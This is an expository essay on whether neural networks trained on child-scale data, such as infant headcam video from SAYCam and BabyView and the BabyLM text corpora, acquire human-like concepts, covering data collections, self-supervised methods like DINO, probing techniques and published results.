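# Do models trained on child-scale experience converge on human-like concepts?

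## Child-scale data, concepts and what "human-like" means

Child-scale data is training material comparable in amount and kind to what one child sees and hears. It can be hundreds or thousands of hours of video from a camera worn on an infant's head, or up to about 100 million words of text, no more than the language a child meets while growing up. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have recently begun to train neural networks on such data and test which concepts the networks acquire, from "ball" and "car" to the way a pushed object moves. The question is whether a network trained on so little data ends up with concepts like people's.

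We can't answer this question by studying the strongest AI models, because they learn from trillions of words and often billions of images, much of which records how people already divide up the world. When one of these models tells cups from bowls as a person would, it may have copied the distinction from sentences and captions in which people drew it. Or the distinction may be so useful for predicting what happens in kitchens that any good learner would arrive at it unaided. Tests on the finished model can hardly separate these explanations. Training a model on only as much experience as a child gets removes most, but not all, of this human record, since a parent who says "cup" is also drawing the distinction for the learner.

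According to the natural abstractions hypothesis, many kinds of learner will form roughly the concepts people use, because of how the world is structured. Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue what people intend or what is good for them. The hypothesis matters to this work because an instruction to avoid harm is of little use if the system's concept of harm differs from ours.

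### The data gap

The psychologist Michael Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) estimates upper and lower bounds on a child's language input, starting from about a million words a month in a talkative household and about a tenth of that in a quiet one. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a yearly contest to train language models on child-sized text, puts the total at under 100 million words by age 13. Developers count a model's training text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training runs, lists 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla, a 2022 model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two latest models on 33 trillion tokens.

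| Learner | Language received | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5, low estimate | 6 million words | Frank |
| Child of 5, high estimate | 60 million words | Frank |
| Child of 13 | under 100 million words | *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* |
| Keen reader of 20, high estimate | 400 million words | Frank |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion tokens | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens | *DeepSeek-V4* |

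DeepSeek's model thus had some 300,000 times the language of a thirteen-year-old, or a little less allowing for tokens being shorter than words. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts such figures into years of listening at 30,000 words a day. Nine trillion tokens would take about 820,000 years, and at the same rate 33 trillion would take three million. The daily rate is generous, so if anything these numbers are low. Some of the training text is now synthetic. Four of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family from a university in Abu Dhabi, were trained on 22 trillion tokens from a project that generated roughly 10 trillion tokens synthetically.

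"Amount of data" is ambiguous because a network usually goes through its training set several times, whereas a child hears each conversation only once. The BabyLM organisers limit entries to 100 million words and, in most cases, ten passes through the data. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) accept that a child may benefit again from remembering a sentence, but they consider it implausible that this amounts to hundreds of repetitions of everything the child hears.

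Networks trained on headcam video, by contrast, get less data than a child does. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network to link words to images on 61 hours of recordings from one boy between the ages of 6 and 25 months. If he was awake for half of the roughly 13,900 hours in that period, the recordings cover just under 1% of his waking time. The transcripts contained 225,000 words, which a child would hear in twelve days to six weeks at the 2 to 7 million words a year that the team took as the normal range. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, had 868 hours pooled from 34 children, or about three months of waking experience. A two-year-old has been awake for eight or nine thousand hours.

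Web-trained vision models learn from far more data than child-scale models do. CLIP, which researchers often use for comparison, learned from 400 million captioned images, about ten thousand times the number of utterances in the 61-hour study. Its images are also easier to learn from. Headcam footage is blurred, objects block one another, and the same few rooms appear repeatedly. Aw and colleagues point out that standard methods do much worse on this footage than on tidy photo collections, so part of the gap between children and models is in how well they learn from ordinary experience, regardless of its quantity.

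Frank offered three explanations for children's efficiency, any or all of which could be true. Evolution may have prepared infants to learn before they encounter any words. Sight, touch and the other senses connect words to things. And much of what a child hears comes from people who are talking with that child and adjusting to the replies. He added that some of the apparent difference might come from giving children simple, well-supported tasks and giving models hard ones, though he expected a gap to remain under fairer tests.

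### What the networks are and how they learn

A neural network is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a picture or a sentence as numbers and outputs other numbers, which might represent a guess at the next word. Training sets the weights without anyone writing rules about particular things, such as cups. A program measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this across the dataset.

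In self-supervised learning, the right answers come from the raw data rather than from human labels. A language model predicts the next word from the start of a sentence, and the right answer is the word that actually comes next. Aw and colleagues trained their network to fill in the rest of a video frame, given a tenth of its patches and a whole frame from less than half a second earlier. Vong and colleagues used contrastive learning, which makes the network's representations of an image and an utterance more similar if the two occurred at the same moment and less similar if they didn't.

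These representations are called embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that stands for an image, word or sentence inside the network. One can treat the numbers as coordinates, so that items the network handles alike lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

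It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Data alone never determines what a learner concludes. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* includes Vong's example of a baby who hears "cup" and has to work out that the word means a container for drink, rather than anything with a hole in it or anything of that colour. All three meanings might fit everything the baby has seen so far. A learner's inductive bias is whatever in its design makes it prefer one generalisation over the others before it sees the data. Every learner has some inductive bias, including neural networks, and the debate is about how strong and how specific it needs to be.

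The training method can also introduce inductive bias. *Beyond learnability* (Yuan, 2024) describes a common technique in which researchers crop or rotate an image and train the network to treat the altered copies as the same thing. Yuan notes the argument that this mimics what a child experiences naturally by moving around an object and handling it. That may be true, but researchers who decide that a cropped image of a cup still shows the same cup have given the network a small piece of knowledge about objects, even if the network is described as having no strong biases.

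### Reading a concept out of a network

Researchers infer whether a network has a concept such as "cup" from what the network does, because no part of it is labelled "cup". In a forced-choice test, they compute embeddings of the word "cup" and of four pictures, and count the picture whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the word's as the network's answer. Guessing gives 25%. If the network was trained without words, they can fit a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels on the frozen network's embeddings. For an embedding $z$, the probe computes $w\cdot z+b$ and answers "cup" when the result is above zero. A good score shows that the embeddings hold the information in an accessible form, but not that the network grouped cups together by itself, because the probe learned the category boundary from human labels. For text-only models, researchers commonly compare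 the probabilities that the model gives to an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one.

A score on one such test is weak evidence that a concept is human-like. A concept can match people's in three ways, and may do so in some but not others.

The simplest criterion is *extension*, which is whether the network groups the same things together as people do. Given pictures from a kitchen, for example, it should separate the cups from the bowls and jugs.

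*Similarity* is about how alike things are. People find a cup very like a mug, rather like a bowl and not at all like a shoe. To compare a network with people, researchers collect people's ratings of how alike each pair in a set of objects is (twenty objects make 190 pairs), compute the similarity of the same pairs from the network's embeddings, and check how well the two lists agree.

*Generalisation* is how a learner treats new cases, including the mistakes it makes. A person who has only ever used one blue plastic cup will accept a paper or china cup as a cup, but may hesitate over a soup bowl with a handle. A network with the human concept should accept the same new objects and have trouble with the same ones. Mistakes are especially informative because two learners that both score near 100% may have reached those scores in quite different ways.

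A network might have seen only one kitchen, where the cups are always blue and always on the table. It could pass the extension test on new footage from that kitchen by responding to blueness and tables, but fail on a white cup against a plain background. Another network might recognise cups anywhere but represent them as more similar to tables than to mugs, because cups and tables appear together. It would pass on extension and fail on similarity. A third might judge similarity much as people do overall, yet fail on extension because it draws the boundary between cup and bowl where no person would.

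The network of Vong and colleagues chose correctly 61.6% of the time on frames from the boy's own recordings, but only 34.7% of the time on isolated objects against a white background. Chance was 25% on both tests. Unfamiliar pictures do not account for the whole drop, because the harder test also covered more words, a few of which had occurred only three times in training. Still, quoting only the higher figure would give a misleading idea of how well the network's concepts generalized.

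### Nativism, empiricism and what a trained network can show

Researchers have long disputed where children's concepts come from. Nativists hold that some concepts, or their foundations, are innate. The Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls these foundations core knowledge. The introduction to 新京报's *《婴儿知道什么》* (2026), an extract from her book, lists what core knowledge covers: objects and how they move, number, shape, space, the aims and costs of other people's actions, and who is close to whom. Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT expresses a related view in MIT's *what children can teach us about building better ai*, that humans are "intelligent from the start". Empiricists reply that general-purpose learning from experience can largely explain children's concepts. Aw and colleagues' distinction between innate learning machinery and innate content allows for a middle position. An infant could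 be born with a good way of predicting the next moment, for example, without being born with the concept of an object.

Child-scale networks bear on this dispute only indirectly. Yuan splits the problem into input data, learning machinery and learning outcome. An experiment on headcam video uses input close to a child's and examines the outcome, but the learning machinery is still a computer's. If it succeeds, it shows that some network can learn the concept from this data. That weakens one nativist argument, that experience is too thin and messy to be the source of the concept. It leaves open whether children learn the concept this way, and Vong and colleagues accept that their result does not rule out richer mechanisms in the child. They also list differences between their network and a child. The network was trained on separate still frames, repeated many times, and on typed words with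 the boundaries already marked. It could not reach for anything, but it did benefit from footage in which the boy had pointed the camera at whatever interested him.

Failure is harder to interpret. A network may fail to learn a concept because the concept needs innate content, because 61 hours of footage is too little, because the camera doesn't record touch, or because the training method was poor. A later method may succeed on the same footage.

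The shape of the learning curve is the best evidence that the difference between learnability and child learning matters. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) models a child as learning a word once hearings of it have added up to a threshold. The child's ability grows as $\kappa \log t$, where $t$ is age. If $\kappa$ is 1, every hearing contributes equally. If it is above 1, later hearings contribute more, so an older child needs fewer of them to learn a word. Estimates of $\kappa$ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. The corresponding figure clustered around 1 for small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Frank measured the children's learning by parents' reports of which words they said, and the models' by how predictable each word became, but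 this is unlikely to fully explain such a large difference in how children and models learn from child-scale data.

However, Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, describes a network trained on a thousand days of audio from infants' surroundings, whose vocabulary grew in step with that of real children. If this holds up, Frank's contrast may apply to the text-trained models he tested and not to networks in general. Even then, quite different mechanisms can produce the same growth curve. Researchers who train such models tend to be careful about this. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), for example, states that its models "are not cognitive models of children", only general statistical learners whose results can usefully be compared with a child's.

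The mismatch between network and child is a defect for developmental psychology, but it is closer to an advantage for testing the natural abstractions hypothesis, which concerns learners that differ from one another. If a network arrived at people's concept of a cup by learning differently from a child, that would be better evidence for the hypothesis than a faithful copy of a child arriving at it, provided that the network's designers had not built the human concept into its biases or training recipe.

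## What headcam recordings and child-directed speech contain

Human concepts can also reach a network through its training data, so the data's content matters as well as its amount. Most experiments on headcam video use either the SAYCam or the BabyView collection. Most experiments on text combine CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, with a lot of other text.

### The video collections

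*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) follows three children from about 6 to 32 months. Parents fitted a small camera to the child's forehead for about two hours a week, ideally in one session at a fixed time and another at a random time. Sam lived near Adelaide, Alice in San Diego and later New York State, and Asa in New York State. All three were only children at the time, their families spoke only English, and their mothers were all psychologists. The 61 hours of video described in the previous section are Sam's.

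Doctors diagnosed Sam with autism at age three, after the recordings had ended. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake cite research that found limited differences between what caregivers say to autistic toddlers and to others, so his autism probably didn't make the speech he heard unusual. This finding doesn't show whether autism affected where he pointed the camera.

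Published totals for the hours of footage in SAYCam differ. Sullivan and colleagues give both "more than 415" and "well over 500" in the same paper, *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) gives 472, and *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives 478. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) lists 221 hours from Sam, 141 from Alice and 137 from Asa. By 2021, college students had transcribed a sixth of the footage, which came to about 236,000 words. For the rest, researchers rely on speech-recognition software.

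BabyView is larger than SAYCam, and its video is sharper. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes the first release, which contains 868 hours from 31 families, recorded with a GoPro camera on a child's safety helmet. The camera's vertical field of view is about 100 degrees, compared with 70 for SAYCam, so a parent's face and the toy in the child's hands can appear in the same frame. BabyView also has better sound, and motion sensors record how the child's head moves. The families are more varied than SAYCam's but still not typical. In 24 of the 31, a parent had a graduate degree, and seven were families of researchers in cognitive development.

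The recorded hours are spread unevenly across children. One child supplied 132 of them, which Aw and colleagues used as a separate training set. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that the largest set of transcripts from a single BabyView family has about 726,000 tokens. A child at the low end of the normal range of language exposure would hear that much in four or five months.

The BabyView project now lists 894 hours of headcam recordings in its first release and 1,428 in its second, though researchers were still training models on the 868-hour version in November 2026. The project aims for 4,000 hours, roughly the time one child is awake in a year, and expects to keep recording through the 2026–27 academic year.

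A project at Princeton has recorded far more of each child's life than headcams have, but not from the child's viewpoint. In *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) installed fixed cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 homes, where 17 infants lived, and ran them for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. The raw recordings total 1.18 million hours, but several devices ran at once and many filmed empty rooms. In the eight homes fully processed so far, software found between about 1,500 and 6,200 hours per home in which the infant was present and someone was speaking.

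Raviv and colleagues had enough speech from each home to test whether short recordings from many families add up to a typical childhood. They compared word frequencies in the eight homes and in CHILDES, counting a word as shared by two sources if its frequencies were within a factor of two. On average, about 52% of words were shared by no more than four of the nine sources. Nouns varied more than verbs, presumably because each home has its own people, objects and routines. A pooled dataset such as BabyView therefore describes an average household rather than any child's actual one, which is a reason to train some networks on one child at a time.

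### How often the words match the view

A network can learn "ball" from headcam video most easily when someone says the word while a ball is in view. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 English-speaking children aged 5 to 36 months in BabyView.

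Their measure of visual-verbal match relies on the web-trained network CLIP, which can embed both sentences and pictures. They took one video frame per second during each utterance and computed the cosine similarity between the utterance's embedding and each frame's. The highest value became the score:

$$s(u)=\max_{f\in F(u)}\cos\big(T(u),\,I(f)\big)$$

Here $F(u)$ is the set of frames that occur during utterance $u$, $T(u)$ is the embedding of its words and $I(f)$ is the embedding of frame $f$. If an utterance lasted two seconds and its frames had cosines of 0.21 and 0.27, it would score 0.27. Tan and colleagues called an utterance highly matched if it scored at least 0.24, a threshold from earlier work. CLIP cosines are far below 1 even for apt captions, so 0.24 is not as low as it sounds.

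"There's your green chair" scored above the threshold. Low-scoring utterances were often about absent things ("when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows") or meant for another adult.

To check the score, the team tested 80 English-speaking adults on 732 pairs of frames and utterances. Some saw an utterance and picked its frame from four options, and others saw a frame and picked its utterance. They did little better than chance on pairs with low scores and steadily better as the score rose, reaching 50% correct at a score of about 0.25, which is roughly the threshold.

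By this measure, only 12.64% of utterances were highly matched. The share was close to 8% in some families and around 16% in others. If the average held for the 40,000 or so utterances in Sam's 61 hours, about 5,000 would have described what he was looking at. In datasets of captioned photographs, by contrast, the text is written to describe the picture.

The measure makes errors in both directions. CLIP gave a fairly high score to "Should I get you a fork?" in a kitchen with no fork in view, and to some sentences that a parent was reading aloud from a visible page, where the printed words may have helped. But the measure leaves out the edges of the frame, and it misses a ball that rolls into view a second after someone names it. People also began to beat chance at lower scores than CLIP did. I think the true figure is more likely above 12.6% than below it, but even if it were double, about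 three quarters of what these children heard would not describe the scene in front of them.

Adults' utterances matched what the camera showed more often than the children's own, and longer utterances more often than short ones. Utterances containing concrete words also scored higher, though this may be because people name a chair they can already see or because hearing "chair" makes the child look at it. Tan and colleagues had expected matches to become rarer as children grew and conversations included more absent things, but they found this only for the longest utterances. All the families spoke English and lived in the United States, and parents elsewhere may point things out more or less often.

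Researchers who train networks on this footage often discard moments when the speech matches the video poorly. Wang and colleagues kept only clips in which a web-trained model detected some similarity between the two, which reduced SAYCam from 478 hours to 138. This filtering makes learning easier, but it makes the child-scale network's training data depend on a model trained on internet data.

### Transcripts and text corpora

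CHILDES contains hand-transcribed conversations between caregivers and children from birth to age 13. Its English part has about 29 million words. Researchers often describe CHILDES as child-directed speech, meaning what caregivers say to a child. In *BabyBabelLM*, Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) list the usual features of such speech: short, simple sentences, a lot of repetition, and a vocabulary mostly about everyday topics and the child's surroundings. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out that a significant proportion of CHILDES is the children's own talk. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024), Feng, Goodman and Frank kept the children's turns because a conversation makes little sense with only one side.

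The BabyLM organisers needed more text than this for their contest, and the first corpora they released came mostly from other sources. CHILDES supplied about 5% of each corpus: 4.2 million of the 100 million words in the larger one and 0.44 million of the 10 million in the smaller. The table compares the larger corpus in *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (2023) with the 2026 version in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*.

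| Source of text | 2023, million words | 2026, million words |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 4.2 | 28.4 |
| Film and television subtitles | 31.3 | 21.8 |
| Children's books and stories | 8.8 | 25.5 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Conversation from two other speech corpora | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| Educational video subtitles | 10.2 | none |
| Standard Wikipedia | 10.1 | none |
| General books | 9.5 | none |

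The corpus changed most in 2024, when the BabyLM organisers included all the English CHILDES transcripts. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) gives their new share as 29%, counting both caregivers' and children's words. A year earlier, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* estimated that all the available transcribed child-directed speech came to under 10 million words. If that estimate is right, speech to children makes up less than a tenth of even the current corpus. Contestants may also substitute their own text, and the winning 10-million-word entry in the third contest used no child-directed speech.

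The mixture is defensible because children overhear adults, watch films and listen to stories, and the 100-million-word limit comes from an estimate that counts overheard speech. But *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* cites an analysis that found more toxic and hateful sentences in the BabyLM corpus than in the training text of BERT, a language model from 2018. The 2026 corpus has been filtered to remove them. A model trained on the earlier versions could have picked up ideas about insults or violence that no caregiver had expressed to a child.

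BabyBabelLM extends the approach to 45 languages. Jumelet and colleagues gathered transcripts, schoolbooks, children's books and child-friendly subtitles, and adjusted the size of each dataset for how much text a language needs to express the same content. Nine languages have the equivalent of 100 million English words, 15 have 10 million and 21 have one million. Where suitable material ran out, the team mainly added more subtitles. The mix of sources therefore varies by language, and the Dutch dataset, for example, contains very little transcribed speech. When models trained on different languages behave differently, the cause may be the kind of text rather than the language.

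### What the recordings leave out

If Sam pushes a cup off a table, the video shows the cup falling but doesn't record its weight, the feel of its handle or Sam's intention to push it. BabyView's motion sensors could help a network tell the movement of the child's head from the movement of objects, but they don't measure what the hands are doing.

Headcam video also gives only a rough idea of where the child is looking. In eye-tracking studies, 80% of infants' and children's gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the headcam image, according to *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025). In BabyView, a circle of that radius would cover about a sixth of the frame, large enough to hold a cup, a spoon and a parent's hand. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) used recordings of 38 toddlers and their caregivers with eye-tracking,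 so the researchers could crop each frame around the point of gaze. SAYCam and BabyView have no eye-tracking data.

The network also cannot choose what to look at next. A child who wonders what is inside a box can open it, but the network gets the same footage regardless of what it has learned.

Most of each child's life is missing too. Sam's 221 hours amount to about 2.5% of his waking time between 6 and 30 months, assuming he was awake half the time, and they are not a random sample. Most of Asa's recordings come from between 7 and 10 in the morning. BabyView parents decide when to record, can withdraw any footage within six months, and don't film bathtime. Tantrums, quarrels and punishments are probably rarer in the videos than in the children's lives, which matters for concepts such as harm and fairness. Later deletion seems to have less effect than the choice of when to record. Families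 in the Princeton project asked to delete only 297 hours in total, although they could also switch the cameras off.

### What is already human in the data

People made nearly everything in a typical indoor frame. Manufacturers design cups for drinking and bowls for eating, so a network that separates the two is partly recovering a distinction that people built into the objects. Human choices shape picture books even more, because an illustrator has decided which features make a drawing recognisable as a cow.

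Headcam recordings also capture a child's viewpoint, which a camera on a shelf in the same room would not. When a toddler picks up a toy, holds it close and turns it round, the headcam records a run of frames in which the toy fills much of the view from several angles.

Speech conveys human categories most directly, as when a parent says "cup". Transcription adds more human structure by dividing a stream of sound into separate, correctly spelled words. Long and colleagues suspect that this is one reason language models perform better on children's data than vision models do, since the transcripts resemble the text language models usually learn from, while the video has had no comparable preparation.

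The software that produces the transcripts learned from a large amount of human speech, and it can insert words that nobody said. When Long and colleagues checked it against their own transcripts, it made 26 errors per 100 words for adults speaking around children aged 6 to 18 months. For the children of that age who wore the cameras, it made 108 errors per 100 words, often because it had turned babble into sentences. A network trained on those transcripts would learn partly from English sentences that the infant never said. The software's training on human speech therefore complicates any claim that such a network found people's concepts by itself.

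## Visual categories learned from headcam video without words

Speech adds human categories to the training data, so several teams have trained networks on the images alone. If a network trained without the word "cup" still represents cups differently from bowls, the distinction must come from the images, including how people designed the objects in them, or from the training method.

### How a network learns from unlabelled frames

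In an early attempt in 2020, Orhan and colleagues cut each child's SAYCam video into 288-second episodes (about 2,760 for Sam) and trained a network to identify which episode a frame came from. Within an episode, the child's head turns and the light changes, but the room and most of the things in it don't. To match frames to the right episode, the network has to ignore the quick changes and represent what stays the same.

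The team called this method temporal classification. They tested it with linear probes on 26 categories they had labelled in Sam's frames, such as cat, car and chair, and it beat both contrastive methods they tried. Networks trained on Alice's or Asa's video also did well on Sam's frames, although they had not been trained on any footage of his home. But when the team mapped which part of a picture the answer "cat" depended on, the region was usually larger than the cat, so the network was probably using the cat's surroundings as well.

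Most later work uses self-distillation, and in particular DINO, a method that Facebook researchers published in 2021. DINO treats each frame as a separate picture and repeats the same cycle millions of times:

1. A program makes two altered copies of a frame. It crops each copy at random and may also flip it, blur it, change its colours or turn it grey.
2. One copy goes into a "student" network and the other into a "teacher" network of the same design. Each network outputs a set of percentages, $p^S$ and $p^T$, spread over a long list of slots that have no names.
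3. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its percentages closer to the teacher's. The quantity it reduces is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_k p^T_k \log p^S_k$, where $k$ runs over the slots.
4. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's: $\theta_T \leftarrow m\,\theta_T + (1-m)\,\theta_S$, with $m$ just below 1.

The teacher is therefore only a running average of past students. It can still improve the student because it receives a different copy of the frame, and the averaging passes any improvement in the student back to the teacher. Training would fail if the student and teacher took the shortcut of giving every picture the same output. DINO prevents this by adjusting the teacher's percentages so that no slot dominates across pictures, while each picture still gets a fairly definite answer.

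Categories might emerge from this procedure even though it uses none. Suppose one copy shows the handle of a blue cup and the other, turned grey, shows its rim. The network cannot rely on colour to match them, and they share few pixels. Their outputs will match if the network represents something that goes with both handles and rims, such as the presence of a cup. A different cup has a similar handle and rim, so it will tend to get a similar embedding. However, both copies also show parts of the same kitchen, and representing the kitchen would make the outputs match just as well.

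Masked autoencoders learn by reconstruction instead. The program hides about three quarters of a picture's patches, and the network must fill in the missing pixels. Learning categories helps here too, since a network that has learned how dogs are built can place the hidden legs. But the score depends on every pixel, so the network must also track exact shades and textures, and it can fill many gaps just by continuing nearby edges. Masking has the advantage of needing only cropping and flipping, so researchers build in fewer of their own assumptions about which changes leave an object the same.

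### What networks trained on one child's video can do

*Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) reports the most thorough test of these methods on SAYCam. Orhan and Lake trained separate networks on each child's video and another on all three children's video combined. Most were vision transformers, which split a picture into small patches and learn how the patches relate. These networks started with no built-in information about which patches were next to each other.

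The team then froze the networks and tested them on nine tasks. Seven involved sorting pictures: Sam's own frames, household objects on a white background, 50 objects filmed against changing backgrounds, places, and three large sets of photographs, one of them distorted. The other two involved outlining objects. For comparison, the team trained the same kind of network on ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories) and on 200 hours each of Kinetics (short YouTube clips) and Ego4D (headcam video from adults). DINO did best of the three training methods and masked reconstruction did worst, so the scores below are for DINO, averaged over the nine tasks and given as a percentage of the score of the network trained on all of ImageNet.

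| Training data | Amount | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 1.28 million photographs | 100 |
| Kinetics | 200 hours | 74.5 |
| All three children | 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Sam | 194 hours | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 128,000 photographs | 69.7 |
| Alice | 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Ego4D | 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Asa | 137 hours | 64.5 |
| None (untrained network) | none | 18.6 |

The standard errors are 6 to 8 points for all the trained networks except the ImageNet one, because results differed a lot between tasks, so the order in the middle of the table means little. An untrained network gets 19%, so 70% is about 63% of the way from no training to full ImageNet training. That is still impressive for a network trained on video of a few rooms, especially since the ImageNet network was tested partly on the kind of photographs it had learned from.

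The results were close across the three children, which suggests that the categories don't depend on the details of one home. But the homes were alike in many ways, and the networks shared a design and training method. Adding the other two children's video to Sam's more than doubled the footage but raised the score by only half a point. It took about 3.5 million of Sam's frames to match the results of training on 128,000 photographs, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

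The networks trained on children's video responded more to backgrounds and outlines, and less to the object itself, than the ImageNet network did. Their low scores on the 50 objects confirmed this, because the test backgrounds were new and gave no clue to the answer. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness. A child sees the same cup in the same kitchen every day, and Orhan and Lake infer that a network may need to see objects against many different backgrounds before it can tell them apart from their surroundings.

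They also trained networks to complete a picture from its top half. The one trained on Sam's video usually continued an object's colour, texture and rough outline, but it could not draw plausible legs on a dog. It had not learned the structure of a dog's body, even if it had learned something about dogs as a category. On a standard measure of realism, where lower is better, it scored 55 on household objects, compared with 44 for a network trained on 1% of ImageNet and 24 for one trained on all of it.

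### What a linear probe leaves open

Eight of the nine tasks used linear probes, which were trained on human labels when the network was tested. For ImageNet, the probe learned from all 1.28 million labelled photographs, far more than any toddler gets. A good score on a linear probe doesn't show that the network itself groups images into those categories.

The categories a probe finds can be very different from the network's own. For example, an embedding might have two numbers, one that is 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the garden, and another that is 1 for a cup and 0 for a bowl. A probe can separate cups from bowls perfectly by using only the second number. But a cup in the kitchen (10, 1) is 1 unit from a bowl in the kitchen (10, 0) and 10 units from a cup in the garden (0, 1), so the network's embedding groups these objects by room rather than by type.

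A nearest-neighbour test can detect this problem. It gives a new picture the most common label among the labelled pictures closest to it. It still uses labels, but it can't pick out the useful part of the embedding and ignore the rest. Long and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet for networks trained with DINOv2, a later version of DINO. The network trained on ImageNet got 77.6% with a linear probe and 76.3% with nearest neighbours. The one trained on SAYCam got 52.5% and 42.6%, and the one trained on 430 hours of BabyView got 52.2% and 40.7%. The drop is about 1 point for ImageNet, 10 for SAYCam and 11.5 for BabyView. Apparently, the headcam networks' embeddings contain a good deal of category information, but the distances between pictures depend mainly on other features. The drop was similar for Ego4D, which is headcam video from adults, so the cause is probably headcam video in general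 rather than children's video in particular.

Orhan and Lake offer two pieces of evidence that involve no probe. The first is a map of the 1,000 ImageNet categories that places categories with similar embeddings close together. In the network trained on Sam's video, dogs, birds, vehicles, clothing and musical instruments formed recognisable clusters, which were weak or absent in an untrained network. But each point on the map is the average embedding of all the test pictures in a category, about 50. This means the pictures were already grouped by label, and averaging removes much of the influence of their backgrounds. The clusters therefore show that the network's embeddings of different dog breeds are similar on average, but not that it groups individual pictures of dogs.

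The team also used these maps to compare networks. The maps from the children's video could account for 93% of the variation in the map from adults' headcam video, and vice versa. The figure was 91% for a network trained on 1% of ImageNet, a very different and much smaller set of pictures. The measure hardly distinguishes between these cases, so the high figures are weak evidence that the networks learned similar categories.

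Their other evidence depends less on labels. They picked six photographs and looked up the ten nearest to each in the embedding space. The neighbours often showed the same kind of thing. For an elephant, the mistakes included dogs, monkeys and other mammals, while a thatched roof brought up rolls of hay, which have a similar texture. An untrained network mostly matched pictures by overall colour. Six examples are not many, but they suggest that training on Sam's video shifted the network somewhat from grouping by colour towards grouping by kind, though texture still had a large influence.

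### What makes a child's view teachable

Infants see a few objects again and again. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* describes an older diary study of a boy whose experience of "duck" consisted mostly of a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. To find out whether this is typical, the researchers looked at eight categories, including cups, spoons and chairs, in 11,549 headcam images from 87 meals, recorded by 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. On average, the most frequently seen object accounted for 48% of an infant's views of its category, and the top three for 78%.

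The views of that one cup vary a great deal, because the infant sees it upside down, half hidden or in the sink. The images form clusters of very similar views, with links between the clusters. The researchers built small training sets with this "lumpy" structure from animal faces and computer-drawn objects, and compared them with sets of the same size that showed every individual equally often. Networks trained on the lumpy sets were slightly better at recognising new individuals, with all three network designs and both kinds of picture. The networks learned from labels, though, so the experiment doesn't show that repetition helps a method like DINO. It may well help, since many views of one cup are a natural version of the altered copies that DINO makes.

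Networks also learn to recognise objects better when their training images are centred on where toddlers look. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* tested networks on recognising 24 toys that toddlers had played with while wearing eye-trackers. Training on whole headcam frames gave 78.4% accuracy. Cropping to the centre of the frame raised it to 83.8%, and cropping around the point where the toddler was looking raised it to 86.3%. Crops at random points gave 73.6%. Most of the gain over whole frames thus came from cutting away the edges of the frame, and a smaller part from following the toddler's gaze. The networks also learned more from toddlers' video than from their parents', apparently because toddlers look for longer at whatever they are holding. But the test used the same 24 toys as the training, so it measured whether the networks could recognise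 those toys from new angles, not whether they could recognise new members of a category.

Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (2025), in *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*, tried the same idea on a wider range of categories, using Ego4D. Few of those videos include eye-tracking, so a separate model predicted where each wearer was looking. Cropping around that point raised accuracy only from 49.0% to 50.6% on ImageNet, but from 34.9% to 47.6% on cat and dog breeds and from 25.9% to 30.4% on the 50 objects with changing backgrounds. Recognition of places got worse as the crops got smaller. This pattern supports the explanation that DINO-like methods learn the background because it is in the images. It also means that part of the headcam networks' weakness comes from the camera, which records the whole scene equally sharply, while a child's eye sees sharply only near the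 point of gaze.

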